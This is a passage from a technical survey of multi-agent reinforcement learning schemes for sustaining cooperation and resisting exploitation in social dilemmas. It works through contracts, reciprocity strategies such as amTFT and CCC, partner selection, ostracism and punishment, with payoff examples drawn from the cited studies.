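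DRIVE also depends on truthful messages. An agent that falsely claims a reward of 50 raises its neighbour's modified reward by about 50, and the protocol has no cap. It could reserve this claim for when the neighbour does what it wants. One false reply can also impose a heavy penalty on an honest agent, however many others reply truthfully, because each agent uses the lowest reply it receives. Altmann and colleagues acknowledge that false replies could undermine cooperation, and suggest random audits as a possible remedy.

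### Dominating sets

In larger groups, DRIVE can still penalise a defector when some of its neighbours don't reply. Altmann and colleagues conclude that it penalises defectors exactly when the compliant agents form a dominating set in the graph linking agents that exchange messages. In a dominating set, every agent outside the set is linked to at least one agent in it.

Suppose five agents are connected in a line, A–B–C–D–E. B and D form a dominating set, because A and C are next to B, and E is next to D. No single agent is next to all the others, so two is the minimum. The table shows which defectors can be penalised, depending on which agents reply truthfully.

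| Agents that reply truthfully | Defectors they can penalise |
|---|---|
| B | A, C |
| B and D | A, C, E |
| B, C and D | A, B, C, D, E |

As the middle row shows, a dominating set is not quite enough. If B defects, neither of its neighbours, A and C, replies. The paper's formula is stricter than its wording because it requires every agent, including the compliant ones, to have a compliant neighbour. Graph theorists call such a set of compliant agents a total dominating set, and on this line it takes three agents. Altmann and colleagues make the same adjustment for a group in which everyone can communicate. One agent would be a dominating set there, but they say at least two must comply, one to send the request and one to reply.

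The condition also assumes that the defector sends requests. Altmann and colleagues accept that DRIVE cannot punish an agent that always defects and never reports its reward. The neighbour that replies must also be earning less than the defector. If A exploits an agent outside its communication range and its neighbour B earns more than A, B's truthful reply is positive and increases A's reward. The result therefore depends on who each agent can exploit as well as who it can communicate with.

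### Contracts that the payer cannot abandon

MATE, MEDIATE and DRIVE all rely on agents to apply penalties to themselves. A formal contract removes this weakness by making the payments part of the game. In the scheme that Christoffersen and colleagues developed in *Get It in Writing*, one agent proposes a contract before play begins, and each of the others accepts or rejects it. If anyone rejects it, they play the original game. If all accept, agent $i$'s reward in state $s$ after the joint action $a$ becomes

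$$r_i(s,a) + \theta_i(s,a), \qquad \sum_i \theta_i(s,a) = 0$$

Here $\theta_i$ is the payment agent $i$ receives under the contract, and a negative value means the agent pays. The payments sum to zero, so they only move reward between agents.

Christoffersen and colleagues illustrate the idea with a transfer of 1.5 in the prisoner's dilemma. If a lone defector must pay this amount to the cooperator, each gets −1.5. Cooperating is then better than defecting, whether the other agent cooperates (−1 instead of −1.5) or defects (−1.5 instead of −2). Any transfer above 1 would make cooperating better in both cases. The table compares the rewards an agent learns from under each scheme.

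| Outcome for the agent | No payments | MATE, token of 1 | DRIVE, after repeated play | Contract, transfer of 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | −1 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| It cooperates, partner defects | −3 | −2 | 0 | −1.5 |
| It defects, partner cooperates | 0 | −1 | −3 | −1.5 |
| Both defect | −2 | −2 | −2 | −2 |

The contract's payments change the agents' actual rewards, so a cooperator that meets a persistent defector ends each round with −1.5, more than the −2 from mutual defection. The defector cannot avoid the payment by ignoring a message or by learning from a different reward.

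Contracts also prevent the payment withdrawal seen with LIO, because $\theta$ stays the same for the whole game. In the one-sided Escape Room, a contract could require A1 to pay A2 at least 1 every time A2 pulls the lever and A1 leaves. A2's pay would then not depend on how well it had learned to pull the lever.

### When contracts lead to the best outcome

Christoffersen and colleagues prove that with a sufficiently rich set of possible contracts, every subgame-perfect equilibrium of the extended game maximises the group's total reward. In a subgame-perfect equilibrium, no agent can gain by changing its plan at any point in the game, including in situations that never arise. The theorem covers Markov games in which agents observe the full state.

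The proof depends on the proposer's incentives. Suppose agent $j$ would get $v_j$ if there were no contract. It will accept any contract that gives it more, so the proposer needs to leave it only $v_j$. If the group's total reward is $W$, the proposer keeps

$$W - \sum_{j} v_j$$

where the sum covers all the other agents. It cannot change the $v_j$ by choosing a different contract, so it does best by proposing the one that makes $W$ as large as possible.

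For this to work, the contract must be able to detect when an agent departs from the agreed behaviour and charge it enough to make the departure unprofitable. There must also be only one proposer. With several, the guarantee fails, and an agent may have an incentive to block a good contract if its own could be accepted instead.

The theorem doesn't guarantee that learning agents will reach the equilibria it describes. Christoffersen and colleagues therefore used deep reinforcement learning to train groups of two, four or eight agents in simple games, including the prisoner's dilemma and a public goods game, and in longer games that simulate traffic, pollution and a shared resource. They report that agents with contracts learned socially optimal behaviour.

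These experiments used a family of contracts suited to each game. In Cleanup, for example, a contract paid agents for removing waste, and in Harvest it charged them for picking apples where few remained. The agents had to settle the terms, but the designers had already identified which behaviour to reward or charge for. In an unfamiliar game, identifying that behaviour could be harder than settling the terms.

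Learning to accept contracts is also difficult because everyone has to agree. If untrained agents accept half of all proposals at random, a group of two adopts half of them, but a group of eight adopts fewer than 1%. The agents then get little experience of playing under a contract, and may reject a good one because they haven't learned how to benefit from it. *Formal contracts mitigate social dilemmas in multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Haupt, Christoffersen and colleagues, 2024) addresses this by training agents to play under many contracts before they learn which ones to propose and accept. The method is based on multi-objective reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns to act under many weightings of its goals.

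### Enforcement, hidden behaviour and bargaining power

Christoffersen and colleagues assume that no agent can break a contract once it has accepted it. In a simulation, the environment can easily enforce this by transferring the reward itself. If the agents have different owners, a third party, such as the operator of the platform they share, would have to enforce the contract. The enforcer must be able to observe whatever the payments depend on and collect from an agent that refuses to pay. It could require a deposit before play, but the contract would then protect a recipient only up to the size of the deposit. The agents also have to trust the enforcer, which could exploit all of them by misreporting what happened.

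If the enforcer cannot observe an agent's behaviour, the contract has to base payment on something observable that is related to it. In Cleanup, the LIO giver paid for cleaning shots that missed. A contract would have the same flaw if it paid for firing the cleaning beam rather than for waste removed.

When an enforcer sees only the group's result, transfers alone sometimes cannot solve the problem. Suppose two agents should both clean a river, but the enforcer sees only whether it is clean. Charging one agent when the river is dirty means paying the other, which gives the other a reason to leave it dirty. Charging both would discourage this, but the contract's payments must sum to zero, so the money cannot leave the group. Haupt and colleagues show that a richer set of contracts still increases the group's reward when agents observe only part of the state, though this is weaker than the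 guarantee of the best outcome under full observation.

Enforcing a contract also doesn't make its terms fair. The proposer takes the whole gain, and its partner gets only what it could have got without one. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, an agent that expects mutual defection would accept −2 per round, while an agent that can already sustain cooperation through tit-for-tat would insist on at least −1.

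This means an agent could be exploited if its estimate of what it would get without a contract is too low. In Escape Room with the door worth 10, Chelărescu's independent learners got −1. An agent that judged contracts against that return might accept one that left it with −0.5, although it could guarantee itself 0 by staying put. It should therefore reject any contract that offers less than the baseline for detecting harm, which is the higher of its guaranteed value and its independent return.

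## Withdrawing cooperation and choosing other partners

A contract protects an agent only if someone can enforce it. Without an enforcer, an agent can still stop cooperating with a partner that exploits it, as tit-for-tat does in the prisoner's dilemma, or leave for another partner. But exploitation is hard to distinguish from accident, and an agent that misjudges an honest partner loses that partner's cooperation.

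### Approximate Markov tit-for-tat

Tit-for-tat copies its partner's last move, which doesn't work when cooperation takes many steps. In approximate Markov tit-for-tat (amTFT), Lerer and Peysakhovich replaced the two moves, cooperate and defect, with two learned policies. The agent learns both in self-play before it meets its partner, training the selfish policy on its own reward and the cooperative policy on the sum of both agents' rewards.

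In the game itself, the agent starts with the cooperative policy and keeps a tally of what its partner has gained by departing from it. If the partner takes action $a'$ in state $s$ where the cooperative policy would take $a^C$, the agent adds a debit of

$$D = Q(s, a') - Q(s, a^C)$$

Here $Q$ is the partner's expected total reward if it takes that action now and both agents cooperate afterwards. The agent estimates the difference by simulating many copies of the game, half of them starting with $a'$ and half with $a^C$. A harmless departure has a debit near zero, so it doesn't count against the partner.

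When the tally passes a set limit, the agent plays the selfish policy for $k$ steps, then clears the tally and cooperates again. It chooses $k$ so that the partner's loss over these steps exceeds $\lambda$ times the tally, where $\lambda$ is a constant greater than 1.

The table shows one cycle in the prisoner's dilemma used earlier, with a limit of 0.5 and $\lambda = 1.5$. Defecting against a cooperator earns the partner 0 instead of −1, a debit of 1. Each round of mutual defection lowers the partner's payoff by 1 compared with mutual cooperation, so the agent needs two such rounds to bring the partner's total loss above 1.5.

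| Round | Agent | Partner | Agent's reward | Partner's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Cooperates | Defects | −3 | 0 |
| 2 | Defects | Defects | −2 | −2 |
| 3 | Defects | Defects | −2 | −2 |
| 4 | Cooperates | Cooperates | −1 | −1 |

Over the first three rounds the partner gets −4, but would have got −3 by cooperating. The agent gets −7, which is 1 less than if it had defected throughout. Against a partner that always defects, this cycle repeats, so the agent loses 1 every three rounds.

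A larger $\lambda$ reduces these losses because the agent tries cooperating less often. Lerer and Peysakhovich suggest raising $\lambda$ after each selfish phase. If $k$ started at 2 and doubled after each one, the agent would lose 9 instead of about 330 to a permanent defector over 1,000 rounds. But it would also answer an honest partner's occasional mistakes with longer and longer phases of defection.

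Lerer and Peysakhovich prove that a partner that knows the agent's whole strategy does best to cooperate whenever the agent is in its cooperative phase. This holds if the partner would lose more from permanent mutual defection than its largest one-step gain divided by the discount factor. In the prisoner's dilemma above, this again means a discount factor above 1/2.

In the Coins results given earlier, an agent also scored higher against amTFT by cooperating than by defecting. However, a defector still scored 32 against amTFT, compared with 2 against another defector.

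Lerer and Peysakhovich built the strategy by hand because self-play did not find one like it. They trained policy gradient agents that remembered one round of the prisoner's dilemma, which is enough memory to learn tit-for-tat or Pavlov. These agents cooperated reliably only when the payoffs made cooperating the better choice in every round.

### Judging a partner by one's own rewards

An amTFT agent must see its partner's actions, know its partner's reward function and be able to simulate the game. Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017), in *Consequentialist conditional cooperation in social dilemmas with imperfect information*, dropped the first of these requirements. Their agent, CCC, cooperates as long as its own average reward stays above a threshold

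$$\tau = (1-\beta)\,\rho_{CC} + \beta\,\rho_{CD}$$

where $\rho_{CC}$ is its average reward when both agents cooperate, $\rho_{CD}$ its average reward when it cooperates with a defector, and $\beta$ a small allowance for bad luck. Below the threshold, it plays the selfish policy.

In the game Fishery, two agents live on opposite sides of a lake and cannot see each other. Young fish appear on one side and mature as they swim to the other. A young fish is worth 1 point and a mature one 3, so the cooperative policy is to leave young fish for the partner. In tests on this game, agents using consequentialist conditional cooperation (CCC) kept cooperating with cooperators and soon stopped cooperating with defectors.

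The method guarantees two long-run outcomes in games where average rewards settle to the same level whatever the starting state. If the partner always cooperates, both agents end up with the rewards of mutual cooperation. If the partner holds the agent's average below $\tau$, the partner gets no more than it would from mutual defection.

A partner can exploit the gap between these guarantees by keeping the agent's average just above $\tau$. In the prisoner's dilemma, $\rho_{CC}$ is −1 and $\rho_{CD}$ is −3, so with $\beta = 0.05$ the threshold is −1.1. A partner that defects in just under 5% of rounds keeps the average above this threshold. Over 1,000 rounds, the partner gains about 50 and the agent loses about 100. Against amTFT, a partner can gain only a fixed amount this way, because debits stay on the tally until a selfish phase clears them. With a limit of 2, a partner could defect twice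 without a response, however long the game lasted.

Averaging over the whole past also makes CCC slow to react. After 1,000 rounds of mutual cooperation, a partner could defect for 53 rounds before the agent's average fell below −1.1. Likewise, after 100 rounds of mutual defection, the partner would have to cooperate for 82 rounds against a defecting agent to bring the average back up, which Peysakhovich and Lerer call "giving flowers to apologize". An amTFT agent instead tries cooperating again after $k$ steps.

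The same trade-off would affect an agent that used its average return to guard against withdrawn payments. Suppose a lever-puller in Escape Room gains 0.5 per episode while its partner pays it and loses 1 per episode once the payments stop. It quits when its average return falls below 0, its guaranteed value. If it averages over all its episodes and has been paid for 1,000, it will work unpaid for about 500 more. If it averages over only the last 20, it will quit after 7 unpaid episodes, but a short run of bad luck could also make it quit.

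In Pong, the two strategies gave different results when losses depended on luck. Peysakhovich and Lerer added a "risky" version in which a player that concedes a point loses 20 with probability 0.1 and otherwise nothing, instead of always losing 2. The average loss is the same. The table gives results for 1,000-step games from a new tournament, so the amTFT figures differ from those given earlier.

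| | CCC, ordinary | amTFT, ordinary | CCC, risky | amTFT, risky |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Return with a copy | 0 | −1.6 | −0.2 | −3.6 |
| Safety | −4.6 | −5.2 | −12.2 | −3.1 |
| Partner's gain from cooperating instead of defecting | 3.3 | 2.6 | −5.7 | 2.5 |

In ordinary Pong, CCC, the simpler method, did slightly better than amTFT. In risky Pong, a defector scores ten times on average before the CCC agent loses anything, so the CCC agent kept cooperating, which made defection profitable. The amTFT agent counted the expected gain from each action, so the delay did not affect it. Peysakhovich and Lerer conclude that agents will need to combine evidence from actual rewards with evidence from the expected gains of actions. They also warn that CCC has no general guarantee against a partner whose objective is to destroy value rather than gain from it.

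### Estimating how cooperative a partner is

Both strategies jump between full cooperation and full defection. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Cooperation in Sequential Prisoner's Dilemmas*, built an agent that responds by degrees. It combines the action probabilities of a cooperative policy $\pi^C$ and a selfish policy $\pi^D$:

$$\pi^{w} = w\,\pi^C + (1-w)\,\pi^D$$

The weight $w$, between 0 and 1, is the agent's cooperation degree. To estimate the partner's degree, Wang and colleagues trained a recurrent neural network only on labelled recordings of fully cooperative and fully selfish play. Its estimates for mixed policies still rose almost in proportion to their true degree.

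The agent smooths the estimates over time and sets its own degree of cooperation slightly above the result. This small increment lets two such agents escape from mutual defection. With an increment of 0.05 and perfect, immediate detection, both could climb from 0 to full cooperation in 20 updates. If the partner never reciprocates, the agent cooperates only to degree 0.05.

Wang and colleagues tested the agent in two games. Fruit Gathering, which Leibo and colleagues had already used, is an apple-gathering game with a beam. In Apple-Pear, each agent prefers one kind of fruit but can also take the other agent's favourite. Pairs of these agents reached full cooperation in both games, even when both started out defecting.

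The agent also played with partners that kept switching between the cooperative and the selfish policy, every 50 to 200 episodes in Apple-Pear. It earned more than it would have by always cooperating, and the pair's total reward was higher than if the agent had always defected. A test for exploitation would also compare the agent's own reward with what it would get by always defecting.

Detection was less accurate when partners switched quickly, because the agent was still adjusting to one policy when the partner switched to another. In Fruit Gathering, each new estimate had a weight of only 0.02, so even if the network detected a switch to defection immediately, the agent's cooperation would take 35 steps to fall by half.

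This lag is not always harmful. A slow agent gives too much cooperation when its partner starts to defect, but it also receives more than it gives when its partner becomes more cooperative. In the prisoner's dilemma, these two effects cancel out over many switches, but not if the partner cooperates for a long time and then defects for good. With a weight of 0.02, the agent would give that partner the equivalent of 50 rounds of free cooperation, compared with one round for a strict tit-for-tat player.

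### False alarms and disagreements about fairness

Each of these agents has to balance missed exploitation against false alarms. If one of two plain tit-for-tat players defects by mistake even once, they take turns defecting from then on, and each averages −1.5 per round instead of −1. A second mistake can leave them both defecting every round, for −2 each.

An amTFT agent limits the damage by returning to cooperation after each selfish phase, whatever its partner did during that phase. But small errors in its debits add up over a long game, so an agent that consistently overestimates its partner's gains will eventually retaliate against a cooperative partner. Raising the debit threshold for retaliating makes this mistake rarer, but also lets an exploitative partner gain more.

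CCC sets its threshold from simulated games. In one Fishery example, Peysakhovich and Lerer started from the reward that 90% of games between two cooperators exceeded at each step, then lowered it slightly with $\beta = 0.05$. CCC could therefore mistake up to a tenth of games between cooperators for exploitation at any given step. Most of the simulated games with a defector fell below the threshold after a short time.

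Agents may also disagree about what cooperation is, and better measurement does not solve this problem. Lerer and Peysakhovich define cooperation as maximizing the sum of rewards, and assume that any cooperative policy works equally well with any other. This assumption fails if two agents play Escape Room repeatedly and one expects them to take turns at the lever while the other expects fixed roles. The agent that expects turns will get less reward than it expected and withdraw cooperation, even though its partner is following the policy it learned as cooperative.

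Maximizing the sum of rewards can also leave an agent open to exploitation. In the one-sided Escape Room, where only A1 can leave and only A2 can pull the lever, the cooperative policy has A2 pull the lever every time. A1 cooperates just by leaving, so an amTFT agent playing A2 would never record a debit. It would keep pulling the lever for a reward of −1, whether or not A1 rewarded it, when it could get 0 by staying put.

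Lerer and Peysakhovich note that a designer can train the cooperative policy on a different objective, such as one that penalizes unequal rewards. But two agents can cooperate only if their designers choose compatible objectives.

### Reciprocity towards a partner's learning

The agents described so far learn their policies in advance and then judge a partner by its actions. If the partner is still learning, its early actions will often look selfish even when it is learning to cooperate. Learning tit-for-tat (L-TFT) therefore responds to how the partner learns, testing whether the partner's behaviour over time fits an algorithm that is learning a cooperative policy.

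An L-TFT agent trains a cooperative policy on the sum of both agents' rewards, and uses the same method to model how a cooperative learner in its partner's position would act at each stage. It also fits a flexible model to the partner's actual actions. After each episode, it compares how well the two models explain the partner's recent actions. If the flexible model is clearly better, the agent spends the next episode trying to minimize its partner's reward, which goes further than withdrawing cooperation. It announces this, so the partner can leave that episode out of its own test.

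Pairs of L-TFT agents learned to cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma and Coins. Against an ordinary selfish learner, L-TFT retaliated effectively but earned little itself. A tougher opponent tried to exploit L-TFT by running a copy of the L-TFT test on its own behaviour and defecting only when it expected to pass. Over a long enough run, this opponent also ended up cooperating.

An exploiter that knew a lenient L-TFT agent's settings did profit at first. In the first 4,000 steps of the prisoner's dilemma, the exploiter averaged −0.98 per step while the agent averaged −1.41, still well above the −2 of mutual defection. Against a strict L-TFT agent, an exploiter that knew its settings averaged −1.41 while the agent averaged −1.03. But two strict agents averaged about −1.24 with each other, compared with −1.11 for two lenient ones, probably because the strict agents raised more false alarms.

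To apply its test for cooperation, an L-TFT agent has to know its partner's rewards and assume a family of learning algorithms that a cooperative partner might use. A cooperative partner whose algorithm is outside that family could fail the test.

### Disconnecting from a defector

An agent that can leave an interaction can stop playing with an exploiter. Ueshima, Omidshafiei and Shirado (2023), in *Deconstructing Cooperation and Ostracism via Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, studied the choice to interact separately from the choice to cooperate. Each of two agents used one Q-learning network to decide whether to connect to the other and another to decide whether to cooperate once connected. The agents played only if both chose to connect.

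Ueshima and colleagues let agents change their connection at every step, at every other step or never. They ran 200,000 episodes of ten steps, with 15 random seeds per condition. Connected agents each got 1 if both cooperated and 0 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector got 2 and the cooperator got −1. Agents that did not connect got 0.

When both agents learned everything from scratch, they defected whether or not they could disconnect. Ueshima and colleagues then fixed one agent's playing policy and let it learn only when to connect. The table shows how often the agent with a fixed policy of always cooperating tried to connect at the end of training.

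| Chance to disconnect | After partner cooperated | After partner defected | Mutual cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every other step | 32.7% | 28.5% | Collapsed |
| Every step | 63.4% | 39.9% | Fell after about 100,000 episodes, then recovered |

When it could disconnect at every step, the cooperator learned ostracism, connecting more readily to a cooperative partner than to a defecting one. This gave its partner a reason to cooperate. The protection was incomplete, since the cooperator still tried to connect two times in five after its partner defected.

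Agents with a fixed tit-for-tat policy chose to connect more than 80% of the time, whatever their partner had done, and most of these pairs learned to cooperate even when they couldn't disconnect. They had little reason to disconnect because doing so earns 0, and an agent that defects never earns less than 0. The option to disconnect therefore adds safety only for an agent that can't or won't defect.

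Leaving defectors was not enough to produce cooperation either. When Ueshima and colleagues fixed one agent's connection policy to ostracism but let it learn how to play, both agents soon defected. Its partner had no reason to cooperate to keep the connection, because the other agent defected too. When the connection networks chose at random instead of learning, the agents met in only a quarter of steps and developed almost no mutual cooperation.

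### Choosing partners in a population

With more than two agents, an agent can replace a bad partner with a better one. In *Partner Selection for the Emergence of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Systems*, Anastassacos, Hailes and Musolesi (2019) trained selfish Q-learners to choose their partners for a prisoner's dilemma. In each round, every agent saw every other agent's last move and picked an agent to play with, who could not refuse. Each agent earned a reward of 3 if both cooperated and 1 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector got 4 and the cooperator got 0.

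Agents paired at random learned to defect and kept defecting. When agents could choose their partners, cooperation eventually prevailed, but only after a long period in which this choice made exploitation more common. The episode numbers below are approximate and summarize 14 runs.

| Episodes | What the agents learned |
|---|---|
| 0 to 2,500 | To defect, since they did not yet choose partners well |
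| 2,500 to 5,000 | To pick out cooperators and defect against them |
| 5,000 to 10,000 | To answer defection with defection and cooperation with cooperation |
| 10,000 to 15,000 | To cooperate more often than they exploited one another |
| After 15,000 | To cooperate in a large majority of encounters |

In the second period, agents used what they knew about others to find victims. Cooperators still survived because others picked them so often that some encounters went well. The payoffs also helped, because an exploited cooperator got 0, the same as if nobody had picked it, so being picked by defectors did not directly reduce its reward. In a game where exploited cooperators lose reward, such as the prisoner's dilemma used by Ueshima and colleagues, a chosen agent would need the right to refuse.

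Exploitation declined only once enough agents had learned tit-for-tat. By episode 10,000, about 90% of the chosen partners had cooperated in their last encounter, and a defector that chose such a partner was increasingly likely to face retaliation. Partner choice therefore made conditional cooperation worth learning but did not replace it.

Other agents chose a tit-for-tat player less often in the round after it defected against a defector, because they could see only its last move and it looked like a defector itself. Unconditional cooperators avoided this penalty and earned the most while tit-for-tat was spreading, but they depended on the retaliators to limit exploitation. A longer shared record of conduct could help agents distinguish retaliation from exploitation.

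Anastassacos and colleagues had agents explore by playing 5% of their moves in the dilemma at random. With more exploration, the population went through the same stages faster but cooperated less in the end. With less, the population failed to reach cooperation even in twice as many episodes.

Partner choice can also support punishment. In *Investigating the Impact of Direct Punishment on the Emergence of Cooperation* (2023), populations of learners that could both punish defectors and choose partners cooperated more than those that could only punish.

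### Staying only with cooperators

Simulations like these leave open how much the potential partners need to differ. *The Dynamics of Policy Gradient in Social Dilemmas with Partner Selection* (Russell, Leung and Turrini, 2026) works this out for a simple rule called out-for-tat. Under this rule, a pair stays together only if both agents cooperated. Otherwise, each agent draws a new partner at random from the population.

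In their model, each agent cooperates with a fixed probability within an episode and then updates it by policy gradient. Cooperating costs the agent $c$ and gives its partner $b$. If pairs always stay together or always separate, every agent learns to defect. Under out-for-tat, cooperating in the first of two rounds makes it more likely that the agent keeps a cooperative partner for the second. The total advantage of cooperating over the two rounds is

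$$b \cdot \mathrm{Var}(y) - 2c$$

where $\mathrm{Var}(y)$ is the variance of the cooperation probability across the population. If all agents are equally cooperative, the variance is zero and leaving achieves nothing, because the next partner will be no better than the last.

The condition is demanding. If half the population cooperates 90% of the time and the other half 10%, the variance is 0.16 and $b$ must exceed $12.5c$. The variance of a probability can't exceed 1/4, so $b$ must be more than $8c$ in a two-round game. Russell and colleagues state the weaker requirement that $b > 4c$, but their formula implies $8c$. In the prisoner's dilemma used earlier, $b$ is only $2c$, so two rounds would never be enough.

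Longer episodes relax the condition because agents collect rewards from a good partnership for longer. Even then, the average dynamics never reach full cooperation in this model. The agents become more alike as they learn to cooperate, which removes the differences that made leaving a partner worthwhile.

Russell and colleagues also found that the opposite rule, which keeps a pair together only if both defected, gives exactly the same advantage over two rounds. Under this rule, a defector risks being stuck with another defector, while a cooperator always changes partners. So keeping defectors paired with each other can help, as can keeping cooperators together.

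### Opting out of the game

An agent may be able to stop playing and take a fixed payoff instead of finding another partner. *Evolutionary dynamics in repeated optional games* (2022) studied strategies that opt out in response to a partner's defection, which denies the defector a victim. The model reached almost full cooperation even when the payoff for opting out was small. Always opting out, by contrast, does not lead to stable cooperation in one-shot games.

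Letting agents leave an agreement without penalty can undermine it. In *Emergence of Cooperation and Commitment in Optional Prisoner's Dilemma* (2025), players who could do this accepted joint commitments far more often, but many then abandoned the game instead of cooperating. Tolerating exit still led to higher total welfare when leaving was itself a good outcome and the budget for incentives was small. This suggests that adding a right to leave after signing to contracts like those of Christoffersen and colleagues would attract more agents but secure less cooperation from each.

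*Preferential Partner Selection in an Evolutionary Study of Prisoner's Dilemma*, summarizing earlier simulations, reports that partner choice can favour either cooperators or defectors, depending on the population's structure, how agents choose, and what they lose when others reject them or they don't play. In these three evolutionary models, successful strategies spread through a population, whereas a reinforcement learner has to work out from its own rewards how to use an exit option.

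### When leaving deters an exploiter

Leaving protects an agent if the alternative is better than staying and defecting. It deters the exploiter only if the exploiter does worse afterwards than it would have by cooperating. These conditions can conflict, as they do in the prisoner's dilemma used earlier.

Suppose that a share $p$ of partners cooperate with strangers, the rest defect, and anyone can switch partners freely. An agent looking for a lasting partnership meets on average $(1-p)/p$ defectors first, and scores 1 less against each than if it had also defected. With $p = 1/4$, it loses 3 on average before it finds a cooperator, then gains 1 per round, so leaving is worthwhile if the new partnership lasts more than three rounds.

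Making it easier to find new partners helps victims leave an exploiter, but it also helps the exploiter find new victims. An exploiter that defects against everyone and loses its partner every round averages $-2(1-p)$, compared with −1 for steady cooperation. It therefore does better than a steady cooperator if more than half of the available partners cooperate with strangers.

A delay between partners can deter exploitation. Suppose everyone else cooperates with strangers, but switching partners takes two rounds, with a payoff of −2 in each. The exploiter then gets 0, −2 and −2 in turn, an average of −1.33, and would do better to cooperate. A victim who leaves also gets −2 for two rounds, which is no worse than staying and defecting. If the payoff for waiting were much lower than for mutual defection, the victim would prefer to stay.

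An exploiter can also run short of victims if cooperators stay together once they have found each other, because the agents still looking for partners are then increasingly other defectors. This does not happen when agents can be picked even if they already have a partner, as in the experiments of Anastassacos and colleagues, or when new partners come from the whole population, as in the model of Russell and colleagues. In such settings, an exploiter will keep finding victims unless they can recognise it from its past conduct and turn it away.

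## Punishing exploiters

Punishment is meant to make exploitation unprofitable, whereas a victim that leaves may protect itself without changing the exploiter's behaviour. The punisher lowers another agent's reward in response to what that agent did, usually giving up some of its own reward to do so. The punisher is the victim in direct punishment and an uninvolved observer in third-party punishment. Withdrawing cooperation can only reduce a partner's reward to what it gets from mutual defection, but punishment can reduce it further.

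### When punishment deters

Suppose an agent gains $G$ each time it exploits a partner, others punish it for this with probability $d$, and each punishment costs it $L$. Exploitation stops paying when

$$dL > G$$

In the prisoner's dilemma used so far, $G$ is 1, so if a punishment takes away 3, others must punish more than a third of defections to deter them. If it takes away 1 or less, even punishing every defection will not deter them.

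The same condition applies to selfish learners. For agents that ignore earlier rounds, punishment changes the policy gradient from $-1/(1-\gamma)$ to $(dL-1)/(1-\gamma)$, so they learn to cooperate once $dL$ exceeds 1. But a learner has to defect and be punished before it can learn this, so some exploitation happens even if punishment works perfectly.

If a giver stops paying for work, $G$ is the payment it saves. In Escape Room, a lever-puller owed 1 per episode could deter this if it could impose an expected loss of more than 1 for each missed payment. The main experiments on punishment do not test this calculation, because they use games in which agents cannot pay one another.

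### Why selfish learners rarely punish

Punishment lowers the punisher's reward immediately, while the benefit comes later and goes partly to others. Suppose that one agent in a group of five defects, and that each of the others meets it in a quarter of its rounds. If the defector learned to cooperate, each of the others would gain 2 per meeting, or an average of 0.5 per round. A single punishment rarely changes a policy, so suppose it takes 100, each of which lowers the punisher's reward by 1. An agent that carried out all 100 would need 200 rounds after the defector started cooperating to recover the lost reward, while the other three would gain just as much from the cooperation without losing any reward by punishing.

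Punishment is also hard to learn with ordinary reinforcement learning, for the same reason that a give-reward action is. If the defector's policy changes after the episode has ended, the punisher's return includes the reward it lost by punishing but not the reward it later gains from the change.

Even when everyone would gain from punishment, each agent does best if someone else carries it out. Researchers call this the second-order free-rider problem. *Co-evolution of social reward and punishment under institutional interventions* (Nguyen, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) quantifies it with a model in which a "social punisher" cooperates and gives up $\epsilon$ of its own payoff to take $\delta$ from each defector it meets. Its payoff is therefore lower than a plain cooperator's by $\epsilon$ times the share of defectors in the population. This disadvantage disappears once there are no defectors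 left, but punishers then have no advantage over plain cooperators either, and their numbers can drift too low to deter a new defector.

Punishment also has to be common before it puts defectors at a disadvantage. In the prisoner's dilemma above, with $\epsilon = 1$ and $\delta = 3$, their formulas imply that plain cooperators do better than defectors once more than a third of the population punishes. In a population of only punishers and defectors, punishers do better than defectors only if they make up more than half of the population.

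### Direct and third-party punishment compared

*Investigating the Impact of Direct Punishment on the Emergence of Cooperation* (Dasgupta and Musolesi, 2025) compared direct and third-party punishment in populations of five Q-learners. The agents played a prisoner's dilemma for 2,000 episodes of ten rounds each, and could punish after every round. Under direct punishment, each player decided whether to punish its partner. Under third-party punishment, two randomly chosen outsiders each decided whether to punish one of the players.

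Dasgupta and Musolesi tested direct punishment, third-party punishment, and both together. For each, they either paired agents at random or let agents choose partners by public reputation, a running score of past conduct. They ran each of the six combinations 20 times.

Punishing reduced the punisher's reward by 10 and its target's by 3. The punisher received a bounty only if its target had just defected. The bounty was 7 in one set of runs and 12 in the other, so an agent that punished a defector lost 3 overall in the first set and gained 2 in the second.

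With the smaller bounty, all six kinds of population learned to defect and not to punish. Punishing defectors also improved an agent's reputation, which could bring it better partners, but this did not make up for the reward it lost by punishing. With the larger bounty, all six learned to cooperate, with the differences shown below.

| Punishment | Cooperation at the end | Total reward at the end | Punishment of cooperators | Effect of choosing partners |
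|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | Lowest | Highest | Common early on, then disappeared | More cooperation and more reward |
| Third-party | Slightly higher | Lower | Continued | Slightly slower learning |
| Both | Highest, and reached soonest | Lowest | Continued, with twice as many opportunities | Slightly slower learning |

Direct punishment eventually helped, but for about the first 140 episodes agents often punished cooperators, which discouraged cooperation and lowered everyone's reward. They then learned that punishing defectors was profitable, and had plenty of practice because there were so many. In populations that chose their partners, agents had stopped punishing cooperators by about episode 265. Cooperation rose rapidly from about episode 350, and by episode 475 punishment was rarer than in any other population. This left little pressure on the remaining defectors, who made up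 about 10% of these populations. When partners were random, small waves of free-riding and punishment continued after episode 750.

Agents using third-party punishment mainly punished defectors from the start, so cooperation spread sooner. But they never fully learned not to punish cooperators. Dasgupta and Musolesi suggest that defectors became rare before every agent had enough experience of punishing them profitably.

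The size of the penalties explains why the most cooperative populations earned the least. With the larger bounty, punishing a defector lowers the two agents' combined reward by 1, while punishing a cooperator lowers it by 13. A few wrongful punishments can therefore cancel the gains from a lot of cooperation.

The defector loses only 3, so these results depend on most of the bounty of 12 coming from outside the group. The environment also needs a rule for which punishments earn the bounty. A bounty can also give agents a reason to want others to defect. In the prisoner's dilemma used earlier, a partner's defection lowers a cooperator's payoff by 2, so a net bounty of 2 would offset that loss, and an outside observer that collected the same bounty would gain from the defection.

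### Learning what to punish

*A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions* (Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues, 2021) studies agents that must learn what to punish from one another's behaviour, rather than having the game define the offence. Every agent sees a public record of who had the chance to punish whom, what the situation looked like, and whether they punished. Each agent uses this record to train its own classifier, a neural network that predicts whether the group would punish a given behaviour.

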